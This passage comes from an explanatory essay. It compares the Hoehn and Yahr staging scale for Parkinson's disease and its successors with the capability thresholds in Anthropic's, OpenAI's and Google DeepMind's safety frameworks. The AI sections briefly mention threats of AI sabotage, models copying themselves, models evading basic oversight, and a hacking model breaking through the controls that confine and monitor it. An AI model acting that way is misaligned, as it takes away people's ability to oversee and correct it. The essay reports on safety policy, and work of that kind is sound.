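However, steps that take the same time may differ in severity. The last three steps in the table take almost exactly two years each, but losing the ability to live alone may be far worse than losing a little more balance. The times also depend on the raters. If a doctor wrongly records Stage 3 at one visit, the patient appears to have progressed too early. When Goetz and colleagues reviewed the scale, no one had measured how often a doctor's own ratings vary in this way.

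Other studies broadly support the early part of this timetable. In *Gait alterations in Parkinson's disease at the stage of hemiparkinsonism* (2022), 17 of 42 patients moved from Stage 1 to Stage 2 within a year, compared with about 14 expected if patients progressed at a steady rate with a median of 20 months. *Prognosis of Parkinson's disease* (Sato and colleagues, 2006) followed 1,183 Japanese patients and found that 50% of the men and 63% of the women had reached Stage 3 by the end of the tenth year. Zhao's medians from Stage 1 to Stage 3 add up to about nine years. Unlike Sato and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues found no link between a patient's sex and the speed of progression.

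Individual patients vary far more than the medians suggest. *Association between Fatigue and Hoehn-Yahr Staging in Parkinson's Disease* covers 45 patients over eight years. At the end, 13 were at their starting stage, and the other 32 had moved up to Stage 4 or 5. The two groups had started at similar stages. Those who got worse were older on average (70 versus 66), which fits Zhao's finding that people diagnosed later in life progress faster.

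The choice of patients can also make the disease seem to progress more slowly. In *Decline of olfactory function in Parkinson's disease*, 56 of 90 patients were still below Stage 3 after an average of 14 years with the disease. The figure includes only patients who took part in a ten-year follow-up, so it leaves out anyone who had died by then. The patients were also fairly young, averaging 58 at the start.

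Researchers disagree about how much levodopa slows progression through the stages. Goetz and colleagues report that treatment delays successive stages by about three to five years, but also note that patients in Muller's study reached each stage about as quickly as untreated patients had. These studies therefore don't support telling a patient to expect two years at Stage 3.

### What Goetz and colleagues recommend

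Goetz and colleagues recommend using the original five stages to describe the patients in a study, reporting medians and ranges, and comparing groups with statistical methods that rely only on rank order. The two invented doctors show why a scale can describe a group well despite errors about individuals. They disagree about 30 patients, but each reports 5 patients at Stage 1, 45 at Stage 2, 35 at Stage 3 and 15 at Stage 4. Their errors cancel because neither doctor is stricter than the other. If one were consistently stricter, their descriptions of the group would differ too.

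They also consider the scale useful for deciding who may enter a trial, though how well this works depends on the cutoff. If a trial admits patients up to Stage 3, the invented doctors disagree about whether to admit 8 of the 100 patients. With a cutoff of Stage 2, they disagree about 20, because many more patients are close to that cutoff. A trial with the lower cutoff would have good reason to get a second opinion on borderline cases.

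Goetz and colleagues also see a role for the stage as an outcome, provided that researchers measure the time patients take to reach Stage 3 rather than the change in their average stage. This measure uses the scale's best-supported dividing line. Their recommendation to validate other scales against the Hoehn and Yahr scale is harder to defend, because they found no direct test of the scale itself against a standard.

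For patients who have other illnesses, all but one member of the task force agreed that doctors should "rate what you see", counting every impairment whatever its cause, because trying to subtract the effects of arthritis or a stroke would risk bias and complicate a simple scale. As a result, the stage no longer measures Parkinson's disease alone. A man whose Parkinson's disease is mild, with only a slight tremor in one hand, is at Stage 5 if arthritic knees keep him in a wheelchair, and he can't join a trial that excludes Stage 5.

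## What does the scale leave out, and what have neurologists tried instead?

A Hoehn and Yahr stage can reflect problems unrelated to Parkinson's disease, such as arthritic knees, but it leaves out many of the disease's effects. None of the five stage definitions mentions memory, mood, sleep or blood pressure. *Hoehn and Yahr Stage and Non-Motor Symptom Burden in Parkinson's Disease* (Sobrino-Galindo and Arce-Huamani, 2026) cites a study of 230 patients, 69% of whom named at least one non-motor symptom (one that doesn't affect movement) among their three most troublesome complaints.

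Non-motor symptoms can raise the stage only by taking away a patient's independence. If a woman walks well but her memory is too poor for her to live alone, a doctor may put her at Stage 4. Another doctor who sees only the number will probably imagine someone who can barely move.

The scale also misses some problems with movement. Goetz and colleagues point out that it depends heavily on balance and the legs, so it detects disability in the arms poorly. It also doesn't account for dyskinesias, the involuntary movements that levodopa can cause. Severe dyskinesia can throw a patient off balance, and the result of the balance test then reflects a side effect of the drug as well as the disease. Goetz and colleagues think it may be impossible to stage such a patient accurately.

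### Two measures in one ranking

The first three stages combine two separate measures: how many sides of the body have signs, and whether balance is intact.

| | Balance intact | Balance impaired |
|---|---|---|
| **Signs on one side** | Stage 1 | Stage 3 |
| **Signs on both sides** | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |

Once balance fails, a patient's stage no longer depends on whether one or both sides are affected. If a woman with signs on one side and a man with signs on both sides lose their balance reflexes, they both move to Stage 3, she from Stage 1 and he from Stage 2. A researcher who counts stages will conclude that she has declined twice as much as he has, although both have gained the same new sign.

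The line between Stages 3 and 4 also depends on disability, so a patient's stage can change with their circumstances. Someone who struggles to live alone in a house with steep stairs may manage again in a flat with a walk-in shower, and so move from Stage 4 back to Stage 3 even though their signs are the same.

Each of the five stages also covers a wide range of severity. Stage 2 includes people with slight slowness on both sides and people too slow to work. Goetz and colleagues concluded that a change of one stage is probably larger than the smallest change that matters to a patient (the minimal clinically relevant difference). This helps explain why trials of effective drugs so often found no change in stage.

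The stages also vary in width, which affects which patients appear to get worse. *Baseline Wearable Turning-Derived Signature and Dopamine Transporter-Derived Measures* (2026) defined progression as a rise in stage, and 9 of its 23 patients progressed. Those 9 had started with much milder disease, with an average motor score of 17.5 compared with 38.6 for the other 14. This fits Zhao's finding that patients usually leave Stage 1 much sooner than Stage 2. The other 14 patients' motor scores improved on average, so the stage wasn't simply hiding a decline.

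### What users of the scale think

Before the 2004 review, the Movement Disorder Society sent a questionnaire to its 1,593 members, but only 236 (15%) replied. Nearly all of them had used the scale, but 65% said it didn't represent their patients well. The most common complaint, from 76%, was that the stages left out parts of the disability Parkinson's disease causes. The stages were also too broad for 69%, and 65% objected that patients don't progress evenly from one stage to the next.

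With so few replies, these percentages are weak evidence about the whole membership. Neurologists who disliked the scale may have been more likely to reply. If every member who didn't reply thought the stages covered disability fully, the 76% would shrink to 11%. That is very unlikely, but the true figure could be well below 76%. Anyone can check the complaints themselves against the definitions of the stages, whatever the true figure is.

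### Do the omissions matter in large groups?

Goetz and colleagues replied that awkward cases are too rare to matter much in large groups. This reply is harder to defend for non-motor symptoms, because the scale's definitions don't mention them.

Sobrino-Galindo and Arce-Huamani studied 92 patients at a hospital in the Lima region of Peru. They compared each patient's stage with their non-motor symptom score on the MDS-UPDRS, the 2008 revision of the UPDRS.

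| Stage | Mild non-motor symptoms | Moderate | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 14 | 22 | 3 | 39 |
| 3 | 2 | 23 | 7 | 32 |
| 4–5 | 0 | 9 | 12 | 21 |

The results for the group as a whole support the reply. After adjustment for age, sex and length of illness, the odds of being in a worse symptom category were about 6 times as high at Stage 3 as at Stages 1 and 2, and about 28 times as high at Stages 4 and 5. The second figure is imprecise, with a plausible range from 7 to 114, but even the low end means higher odds.

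The stage is much less useful for deciding which patients need help. At Stages 1 and 2, which doctors usually call mild, 25 of 39 patients had moderate or severe non-motor symptoms. A clinic that looked for severe symptoms only at Stage 4 and above would miss 10 of the 22 patients who had them. The rank correlation between stage and non-motor score was 0.43, close to the correlations of stage with depression and anxiety in Martínez-Martín's study and about half its correlation with independence.

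Sobrino-Galindo and Arce-Huamani recommend checking for non-motor symptoms particularly from Stage 3 onwards, but their results better support checking patients at every stage. Their sample leaves out patients who had died or whom they couldn't contact. They also didn't know whether patients were "on" or "off" their medication when staged, so some of the stages may reflect when patients last took it.

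### Half-point stages

The simplest and most popular fix adds two stages, 1.5 and 2.5, which researchers running clinical trials began to use in the 1990s. Of the survey's respondents who used the scale, 64% chose this version.

Stage 1.5 is for patients with signs on one side and along the midline. At Stage 2.5, which Zhao's study also used, patients usually take a step or two before they recover from the push, which suggests a balance problem but doesn't prove one. The modified version also stops mentioning disability in Stage 1, so a patient with severe signs on one side, like the carpenter in the earlier example, now fits the definition.

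Stage 2.5 has some later support. *A pathophysiological model of gait captures the details of the impairment* (2021) compared how patients and healthy people walk, and found that most of the differences became clear only between Stages 2 and 2.5. Patients at Stages 1 and 1.5 differed from healthy people by similar amounts, so the study gives no reason to separate those two stages. However, a walking test can't detect midline signs in the face or voice.

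When Goetz and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had tested the reliability or validity of the modified scale. They recommended keeping the original until someone did, because results for the original's five stages don't automatically apply to the modified scale's seven. Stage 2 also means something different in the two versions. A patient with a tremor in one hand and a stoop is at Stage 2 on the original scale, which counts midline signs, but at Stage 1.5 on the modified one.

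Researchers don't always agree on what the half-points mean, either. *Brain metabolic and network profiles characterized by comorbid depressive symptoms* (2026) uses the usual definition of Stage 1.5 and adds a Stage 0 for people with no signs. But *Progression of cognitive impairment in Parkinson’s disease correlates with uric acid concentration* (2024) defines Stage 1.5 as signs on one side with impaired balance, which would be Stage 3 on the original scale.

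The decimals also make the scale look more exact than it is. Patients in Zhao's study took more than twice as long to progress from Stage 2 to Stage 2.5 as from Stage 2.5 to Stage 3, although 2.5 looks like a midpoint.

### Scoring each symptom separately

Since the 1980s, neurologists have used the UPDRS to score symptoms separately rather than relying on a single stage. It covers nearly all the movement symptoms, but a 2003 Movement Disorder Society review, *The Unified Parkinson's Disease Rating Scale (UPDRS)*, found that it had ambiguous wording, inadequate instructions for raters and no screening questions for several important non-motor symptoms.

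The society commissioned a revision, which Goetz, Tilley and colleagues (2008) published in *Movement Disorder Society-Sponsored Revision of the Unified Parkinson’s Disease Rating Scale (MDS-UPDRS)*. The revised scale has 65 items in four parts, and raters or patients score each item from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe).

| Part | What it covers | Items |
|---|---|---|
| I | Non-motor symptoms in daily life | 13 |
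| II | Movement symptoms in daily life | 13 |
| III | The doctor's examination of movement | 33 |
| IV | Complications of treatment, such as dyskinesias | 6 |

This arrangement fixes several of the Hoehn and Yahr scale's faults. Each hand has its own scores for tremor, finger tapping and other movements, so a disabled arm shows up clearly. Disability (Part II) and impairment (Part III) have separate totals. Dyskinesias have their own items, which matters because 304 of the 877 patients in the 2008 study had them. The scale also comes with detailed instructions for raters, which the Hoehn and Yahr scale lacked for decades.

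The main drawback of the MDS-UPDRS is the time it takes. A rater needs about 30 minutes, and patients or their carers have to answer 20 of the questions themselves.

It also doesn't provide a single number for overall severity. Goetz, Tilley and colleagues looked for a stable statistical structure across all four parts and didn't find one. Their best model had a fit index of 0.74, below the minimum of 0.90 they had set. The correlation between Parts III and IV was only 0.22, so a patient's examination is a poor guide to the complications of their treatment. Goetz and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report the four parts separately rather than add them together.

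Even the total for one part can mislead. "Slight" (1) means a symptom has no effect on what the patient can do, while "severe" (4) means it prevents a normal activity. A patient with eight slight problems and a patient with two severe ones both score 8, but only the second can no longer do everything they did before. Adding the scores assumes that four slight problems equal one severe one, the same assumption about even spacing that makes average stages unreliable.

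In 2008, researchers had yet to establish how well raters agree on the MDS-UPDRS and how well it detects change over time. Its total score correlated at 0.96 with that of the original UPDRS, but this mainly shows that the two versions measure much the same thing. The Hoehn and Yahr stage is still useful because it gives a doctor a quick description of a patient, which the 65 scores of the MDS-UPDRS don't.

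### Adding a letter for non-motor symptoms

Santos García, De Deus Fonticoba and colleagues (2021) added a letter for non-motor symptoms to the Hoehn and Yahr stage in *Staging Parkinson's Disease Combining Motor and Nonmotor Symptoms Correlates with Disability*. They scored 603 Spanish patients on 30 non-motor symptoms, for a total between 0 and 360. The letters run from A (20 points or fewer) to D (71 or more). With Stages 4 and 5 merged, there are 16 combinations, from 1A to 4D.

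More than 30% of patients at Stage 1 had a C or a D. The 15 patients at 1D averaged 28.6 on a quality-of-life questionnaire where higher scores are worse, while the 101 patients at 2A averaged 7.9. Stage alone would have ranked the 2A patients as worse off. The two groups differed much less in independence, averaging 88 and 92 on a scale where 80 counts as completely independent. The letter therefore mostly reflects suffering rather than a need for help with daily tasks.

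Part of the result comes from overlap between the questionnaire and the non-motor score, which both cover mood, memory and pain. Santos García and colleagues also report that the combined stage had 12.7 times the effect of the ordinary stage on quality of life. That comparison is unfair because they included the non-motor score as a separate factor only when testing the ordinary stage, which left that stage little to explain. The sample also excluded people with dementia and had only nine patients at Stages 4 and 5, so most of the advanced combinations have almost no patients.

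The combined system no longer ranks all patients in a single order. 2C is worse than 1B because both the number and the letter are higher, but the labels alone don't show whether 1D is worse than 2A. Anyone who needs a single ranking has to decide how much each kind of symptom counts, as Hoehn and Yahr did when they gave much weight to balance. AI developers put off a similar decision when they grade each area of risk separately.

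### Staging the biology

By the time movement symptoms appear, patients have already lost at least 60 to 80% of the dopamine-producing cells in the most affected part of the brain, according to *Are we ready for a biological diagnosis of Parkinson’s Disease?* (Cimmino, Di Lazzaro and colleagues, 2025). A drug that slows the disease might need to be given much earlier. In 2024, two groups of researchers therefore proposed systems that define the disease by its biology, so that trials could include people before they develop symptoms.

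Both systems center on alpha-synuclein, a protein that forms abnormal clumps in the brains of most people with Parkinson's disease. Laboratories can now detect the abnormal form in spinal fluid. In *A biological definition of neuronal α-synuclein disease*, Simuni, Chahine and colleagues (2024) combined this test with a brain scan for dopamine loss and a rating of symptoms to create the Neuronal α-Synuclein Disease Integrated Staging System (NSD-ISS). *Five‐Year Disease Progression in Synuclein Seeding Positive Sporadic Parkinson's Disease* (2026) summarizes the definitions.

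| NSD-ISS stage | Abnormal synuclein | Abnormal dopamine scan | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not needed (a rare mutation in the synuclein gene is enough) | Not needed | None |
| 1A | Yes | No | None |
| 1B | Yes | Yes | None |
| 2A | Yes | No | Subtle, with no effect on daily life |
| 2B | Yes | Yes | Subtle, with no effect on daily life |
| 3 to 6 | Yes | Yes | Increasing effect on daily life |

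From Stage 3 onwards, researchers grade movement, cognition and other non-motor symptoms separately, and the worst of the three grades determines the patient's stage. A patient can therefore reach a higher stage because of memory loss alone.

*Neuronal α‐Synuclein Disease Stage Progression over 5 Years* (Simuni, Gochanour and colleagues, 2025) applied the NSD-ISS to 576 people, most with early Parkinson's disease. Over five years, the share at NSD-ISS Stage 4 rose from 13% to 34%, while most participants remained at Hoehn and Yahr Stages 1 and 2. Of the 255 people whose first move up was to Stage 4, 103 got there without meeting the criterion for movement, so the older scale could easily have missed their decline. Half of those who started at Stage 2B moved up within 1.2 years, quick enough for a drug trial. But the researchers set the cutoffs between stages partly with data from this same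 group, so the system needs testing in other groups.

Results from patients with longer-standing disease are less encouraging. Russo and Kang (2025), in *New Diagnostic and Staging Framework Applied to Established PD*, staged 104 such patients and found about 90% of them at NSD-ISS Stages 3 and 4. Cognition alone determined the stage of only one patient. The distribution of patients across stages also implied that someone could progress from Hoehn and Yahr Stage 1 (signs on one side) to Stage 4 (severe disability) while remaining at NSD-ISS Stage 4. The new system seems to distinguish between patients better than the old one in early disease, but less well later on.

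Medication also makes a patient's stage harder to interpret. In the five-year study, 41% of people at Stage 4 dropped to a lower stage after they started taking Parkinson's drugs, compared with 8% at Stage 3. Chahine, Brumm and colleagues (2025), in *Application of new biologic disease criteria for synucleinopathies*, describe a woman in her early seventies who still had few limitations eight years after diagnosis. She was taking a substantial dose of medication, so they couldn't tell whether her disease was mild or her treatment was working well.

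Neurologists have criticised the Hoehn and Yahr scale because a patient's stage hardly changes with treatment. A stage that did change would be a better measure of how the patient is doing, but a worse measure of how far the underlying disease has advanced. When drugs relieve a patient's symptoms without slowing the disease, no single number can measure both.

Cimmino and colleagues also found a contradiction in the order of the stages. Stage 2A is supposed to be further along than Stage 1B, but a person at 1B has an abnormal dopamine scan and a person at 2A has a normal one. Someone at 1B who develops subtle symptoms skips 2A and goes to 2B, much as some patients skip Hoehn and Yahr Stage 2. Both scales combine two measures that can change independently into one sequence.

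The other 2024 proposal, SynNeurGe, avoids this by classifying people without ranking them. It records synuclein, loss of nerve cells and genetic causes separately, and groups people by the combination. *Layered classification in Parkinson’s disease* (Yusufujiang, Zeng and Li, 2026) treats SynNeurGe as a classification and NSD-ISS as a staging system. SynNeurGe can help researchers choose similar patients for a trial, but it doesn't measure how ill those patients are.

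Some people diagnosed with Parkinson's disease don't fit either system. Of the 54 patients for whom Chahine and colleagues had spinal-fluid results, 50 met both definitions. The other four had abnormal dopamine scans but no detectable abnormal synuclein. *From phenotype to biology* (2026) estimates that NSD-ISS leaves out 10 to 15% of patients with typical symptoms, including many with certain mutations. SynNeurGe includes some of these genetic cases, but not patients who have neither abnormal synuclein nor a known genetic cause.

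Other people have abnormal synuclein but no symptoms, and nobody can yet predict whether or when they will become ill. Cimmino and colleagues object to labelling them as having a disease. They also worry that patients who are clearly ill could lose their diagnosis, and perhaps their access to care, because of a negative test. They add that drugs against alpha-synuclein have so far failed to slow the disease in trials, which is a reason for caution about defining the disease by that protein.

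The designers of both systems intend them only for research, and Simuni, Chahine and colleagues call the use of NSD-ISS in clinics "premature and inappropriate". Many countries also couldn't afford the tests, whereas a doctor can assign a Hoehn and Yahr stage with only a few questions and a push to test the patient's balance.

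## How do AI developers define capability levels?

AI developers attach safeguards to their capability levels through if-then commitments, whereas a Hoehn and Yahr stage doesn't commit a doctor to any treatment. An if-then commitment has four parts: a description of an ability, tests for it, a determination of whether the model has it, and the safeguards required if it does.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines a model's capability in biology and chemistry as High if the model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means that the help must go beyond what the same person could get from the tools available in 2021.

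OpenAI's tests for this ability cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release. Testers use the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker would try to get round refusals. For each automated test, OpenAI decides in advance which score suggests that a model may have reached the level.

A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the scores and any other evidence. It can decide whether the model has reached High or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study. If the model has reached High, OpenAI has to protect it against theft and misuse before releasing it. The group advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the leadership makes the final decision.

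AI developers' tests are less direct than a neurologist's. A doctor can push a patient and see the impaired balance that defines Stage 3, but a developer cannot let a novice build a weapon with a model's help. OpenAI therefore describes its automated tests as "proxies". It also treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", since someone may later find a better way to use the model. Even so, its advisory group may clear a model on low automated scores alone.

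### Anthropic's path from safety levels to thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy set out a single series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the one before. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

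Anthropic's early policy required it to run its tests at least every three months and to leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training. After a year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that these lapses hadn't made its models much less safe.

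Version 2.0 relaxed these rules in October 2024. Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six, explaining that the shorter one had pushed teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. It also dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could yet predict the right size. Both reasons are sensible, but looser rules give outsiders less to check, since a company can report being three days late only if it has set a deadline.

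In the same version, ASL came to refer only to a set of safeguards, while a new list of capability thresholds described the abilities that would call for them. Anthropic could therefore respond to a particular ability without moving the whole model up a level. The new version also replaced fixed tests with a rule-out, which required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold.

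In 2023, one of Anthropic's original thresholds for stronger safeguards was a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic included it partly to have some threshold in place while it studied the threats. By 2024 it had decided that this ability, at the level first described, didn't justify ASL-3. Reaching that level would now lead only to more testing and faster preparation.

In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two and added one for state weapons programmes. It also gave up its promise to define the tests for each level by the time its models reached the level below. It explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be good at research and poor at biology, just as a patient might have a severe tremor and good balance. Hoehn and Yahr placed such patients on a single scale, while Anthropic largely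 stopped trying to rank models that way.

### What changed in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, divided the safeguards into two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The other contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, a single company probably couldn't put the safeguards for the highest levels in place by itself. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers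 with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The rewrite left the capability thresholds largely intact but weakened the commitments attached to them. Previously, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed its threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic must then match their standard.

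Neither promise applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless, even though Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for the change. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

Anthropic disclosed more in return. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. Every three to six months, it also issues a Risk Report on its models. If a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see a fuller version and publish a commentary.

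Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still the latest on Anthropic's policy page in early December. It has four thresholds:

- **Known types of chemical and biological weapons.** The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use them.
- **New chemical and biological weapons.** The model can "functionally substitute" for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
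- **Sabotage by AI systems.** People rely heavily on the system and give it access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research.** AI can replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

The sabotage threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. A model could cross the threshold without changing if a company gave it more access, much as a patient can change Hoehn and Yahr stage by moving to a flat without stairs.

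The last threshold has been the hardest to word. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic measures progress by multiplication, so a year at double speed must bring the combined gain of two normal years. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and training becomes three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. A year at double speed must then bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one. A 27-fold gain is three times the normal gain but represents only a year and a half of normal progress.

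Anthropic revised this anchor in April and again in July. The July version clarifies that the threshold isn't met if AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stays steady, because Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that in November the company told investors it had met the threshold, basing this claim on what it expected from future models.

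### OpenAI's two remaining levels

OpenAI used to rate models as low, medium, high or critical. In April 2025 it removed the lower two levels from its framework because they were "not operationally involved" in the work. Levels that trigger no safeguards are less useful in a scale whose main purpose is to trigger them. Neurologists couldn't do the same with Stages 1 and 2 of the Hoehn and Yahr scale, because doctors use them to give each other useful information about a patient even when no treatment depends on them.

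OpenAI defines its High and Critical levels by the kind of danger a model would create. A High model would "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", while a Critical one would create a danger "with no ready precedent". Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model needs safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

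The company applies the two levels to three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full process itself with suitable equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important software flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
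| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Does the work of a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The safeguards required at High differ by category. A High rating in self-improvement requires only stronger security. In cybersecurity, it also requires protection against misuse and, if OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company, against the model acting on its own. OpenAI is concerned that a skilled hacking model might break through the controls that confine and monitor it, which would make every other risk harder to track.

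OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The old framework included persuasion, but OpenAI decided it didn't meet these criteria. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study them without classified information.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review, credits the company with thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together. But the review objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair, because OpenAI's standard is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company's own leaders decide when they have met it.

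### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. The latest version, 3.1, dates from April 2026.

In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels. The company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each level as "the minimal set of capabilities" a model would need for one of them. Three of the five levels concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. The other two concern AI that speeds up AI research and AI that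 fully automates it. All five are labelled "level 1", though none has a level 2.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework also introduced Tracked Capability Levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" them seriously undermining human control. Google DeepMind added these lower levels a year after OpenAI removed its own, but it attached an assessment of the remaining risk to each.

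If a developer tests a model only occasionally, the model might pass a threshold between tests. Google DeepMind tries to prevent this with early warning evaluations, which measure how close a model is to a level, and with alert thresholds set slightly below the Critical levels. Suppose a score of 80 indicates a Critical level and models usually gain 15 points between assessments. An alert at 65 should then identify a model one assessment early. If the usual gain rises to 25 points, the developer must lower the alert to 55 or test more often.

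After an alert, the company examines the model more closely and makes a response plan, which usually includes new safeguards. If the company finds that the model is still far from the Critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead change the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the first threshold was too cautious, but it also lets the company respond to a warning by moving the threshold.

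When a model reaches a Critical level, Google DeepMind needs a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, before a general release. A model below every threshold automatically counts as an acceptable risk, so if the company wrongly concluded that a model was below them all, it would not have to take these extra steps. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new levels but criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement. The review also calls the new governance section, which is only one paragraph long, "thin".

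### How the three compare

The table gives the main weapons threshold as an example of each company's anchors.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
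| Levels | Four thresholds, two of them for weapons | Two in each area | Five Critical and two Tracked levels |
| Example anchor | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | "uplift" to people with low to medium resources, adding expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
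| What follows | The company's planned safeguards, with a delay promised only in certain competitive situations | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A review of the remaining risk before release, and a recommended level of security |

Within each area, the scales have one or two thresholds and so only two or three bands, compared with five stages on the Hoehn and Yahr scale for Parkinson's disease.

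The companies also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A model exactly as helpful as the best of 2023 would therefore provide no uplift by Anthropic's standard, but might provide some by the other two.

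A fixed starting point is still better than a moving one. If developers compared each model only with its predecessor, a long series of small improvements could produce a very dangerous model without any one of them crossing a threshold. However, all three companies can consider competitors' models when they decide what to do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, as long as OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than that developer and doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind may consider other public models when it judges whether a release adds much risk. Anthropic can use a similar argument, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any decision that depends heavily on it.

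Whether a company has crossed a threshold for automated AI research can depend on whose definition is used. Suppose that AI tools triple a company's rate of progress for a year, compared with both 2024 and the fastest earlier period, and that the trend looks likely to accelerate. The company has crossed Anthropic's threshold, which requires a doubling. It hasn't reached OpenAI's Critical threshold on speed, which requires progress five times as fast, although it could still qualify by having a superhuman research agent. It would probably meet Google DeepMind's definition, which requires progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number. An outsider told only that a company has "reached its threshold for AI research" can't tell which of these things has happened.

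### Why use levels at all?

Capability levels can make safety work a condition of launch. Without that condition, a company under commercial pressure can always put off better safeguards until the next model. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, because it needed them to meet the ASL-3 standard. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

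The evidence for this is Anthropic's own account, and nobody knows how quickly the company would have built the classifiers otherwise. But the explanation is plausible, because the work required several teams to cooperate and sometimes give up other goals, and a shared requirement makes such work harder to postpone. The threshold also had an effect before anyone was sure a model had crossed it, because Anthropic introduced the relevant safeguards as a precaution.

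Anthropic also hoped to start a "race to the top", and it notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. All three companies faced the same problem, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the other two copied Anthropic. There is better evidence in the footnotes of OpenAI's framework, where OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that its criteria for choosing which dangers to cover draw partly on Meta's framework.

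Anthropic also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies that a danger was real, but by its own assessment this mostly failed. Levels seem to have worked better for organising a company's own safety work than for convincing outsiders.

### The unfinished upper levels

An if-then commitment is weak if it doesn't specify what the developer will do when a model reaches the threshold, and developers have left this vague for the most dangerous models. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above "largely undefined". Critics can reasonably object that the higher levels, which cover more dangerous models, had the greatest need for firm rules.

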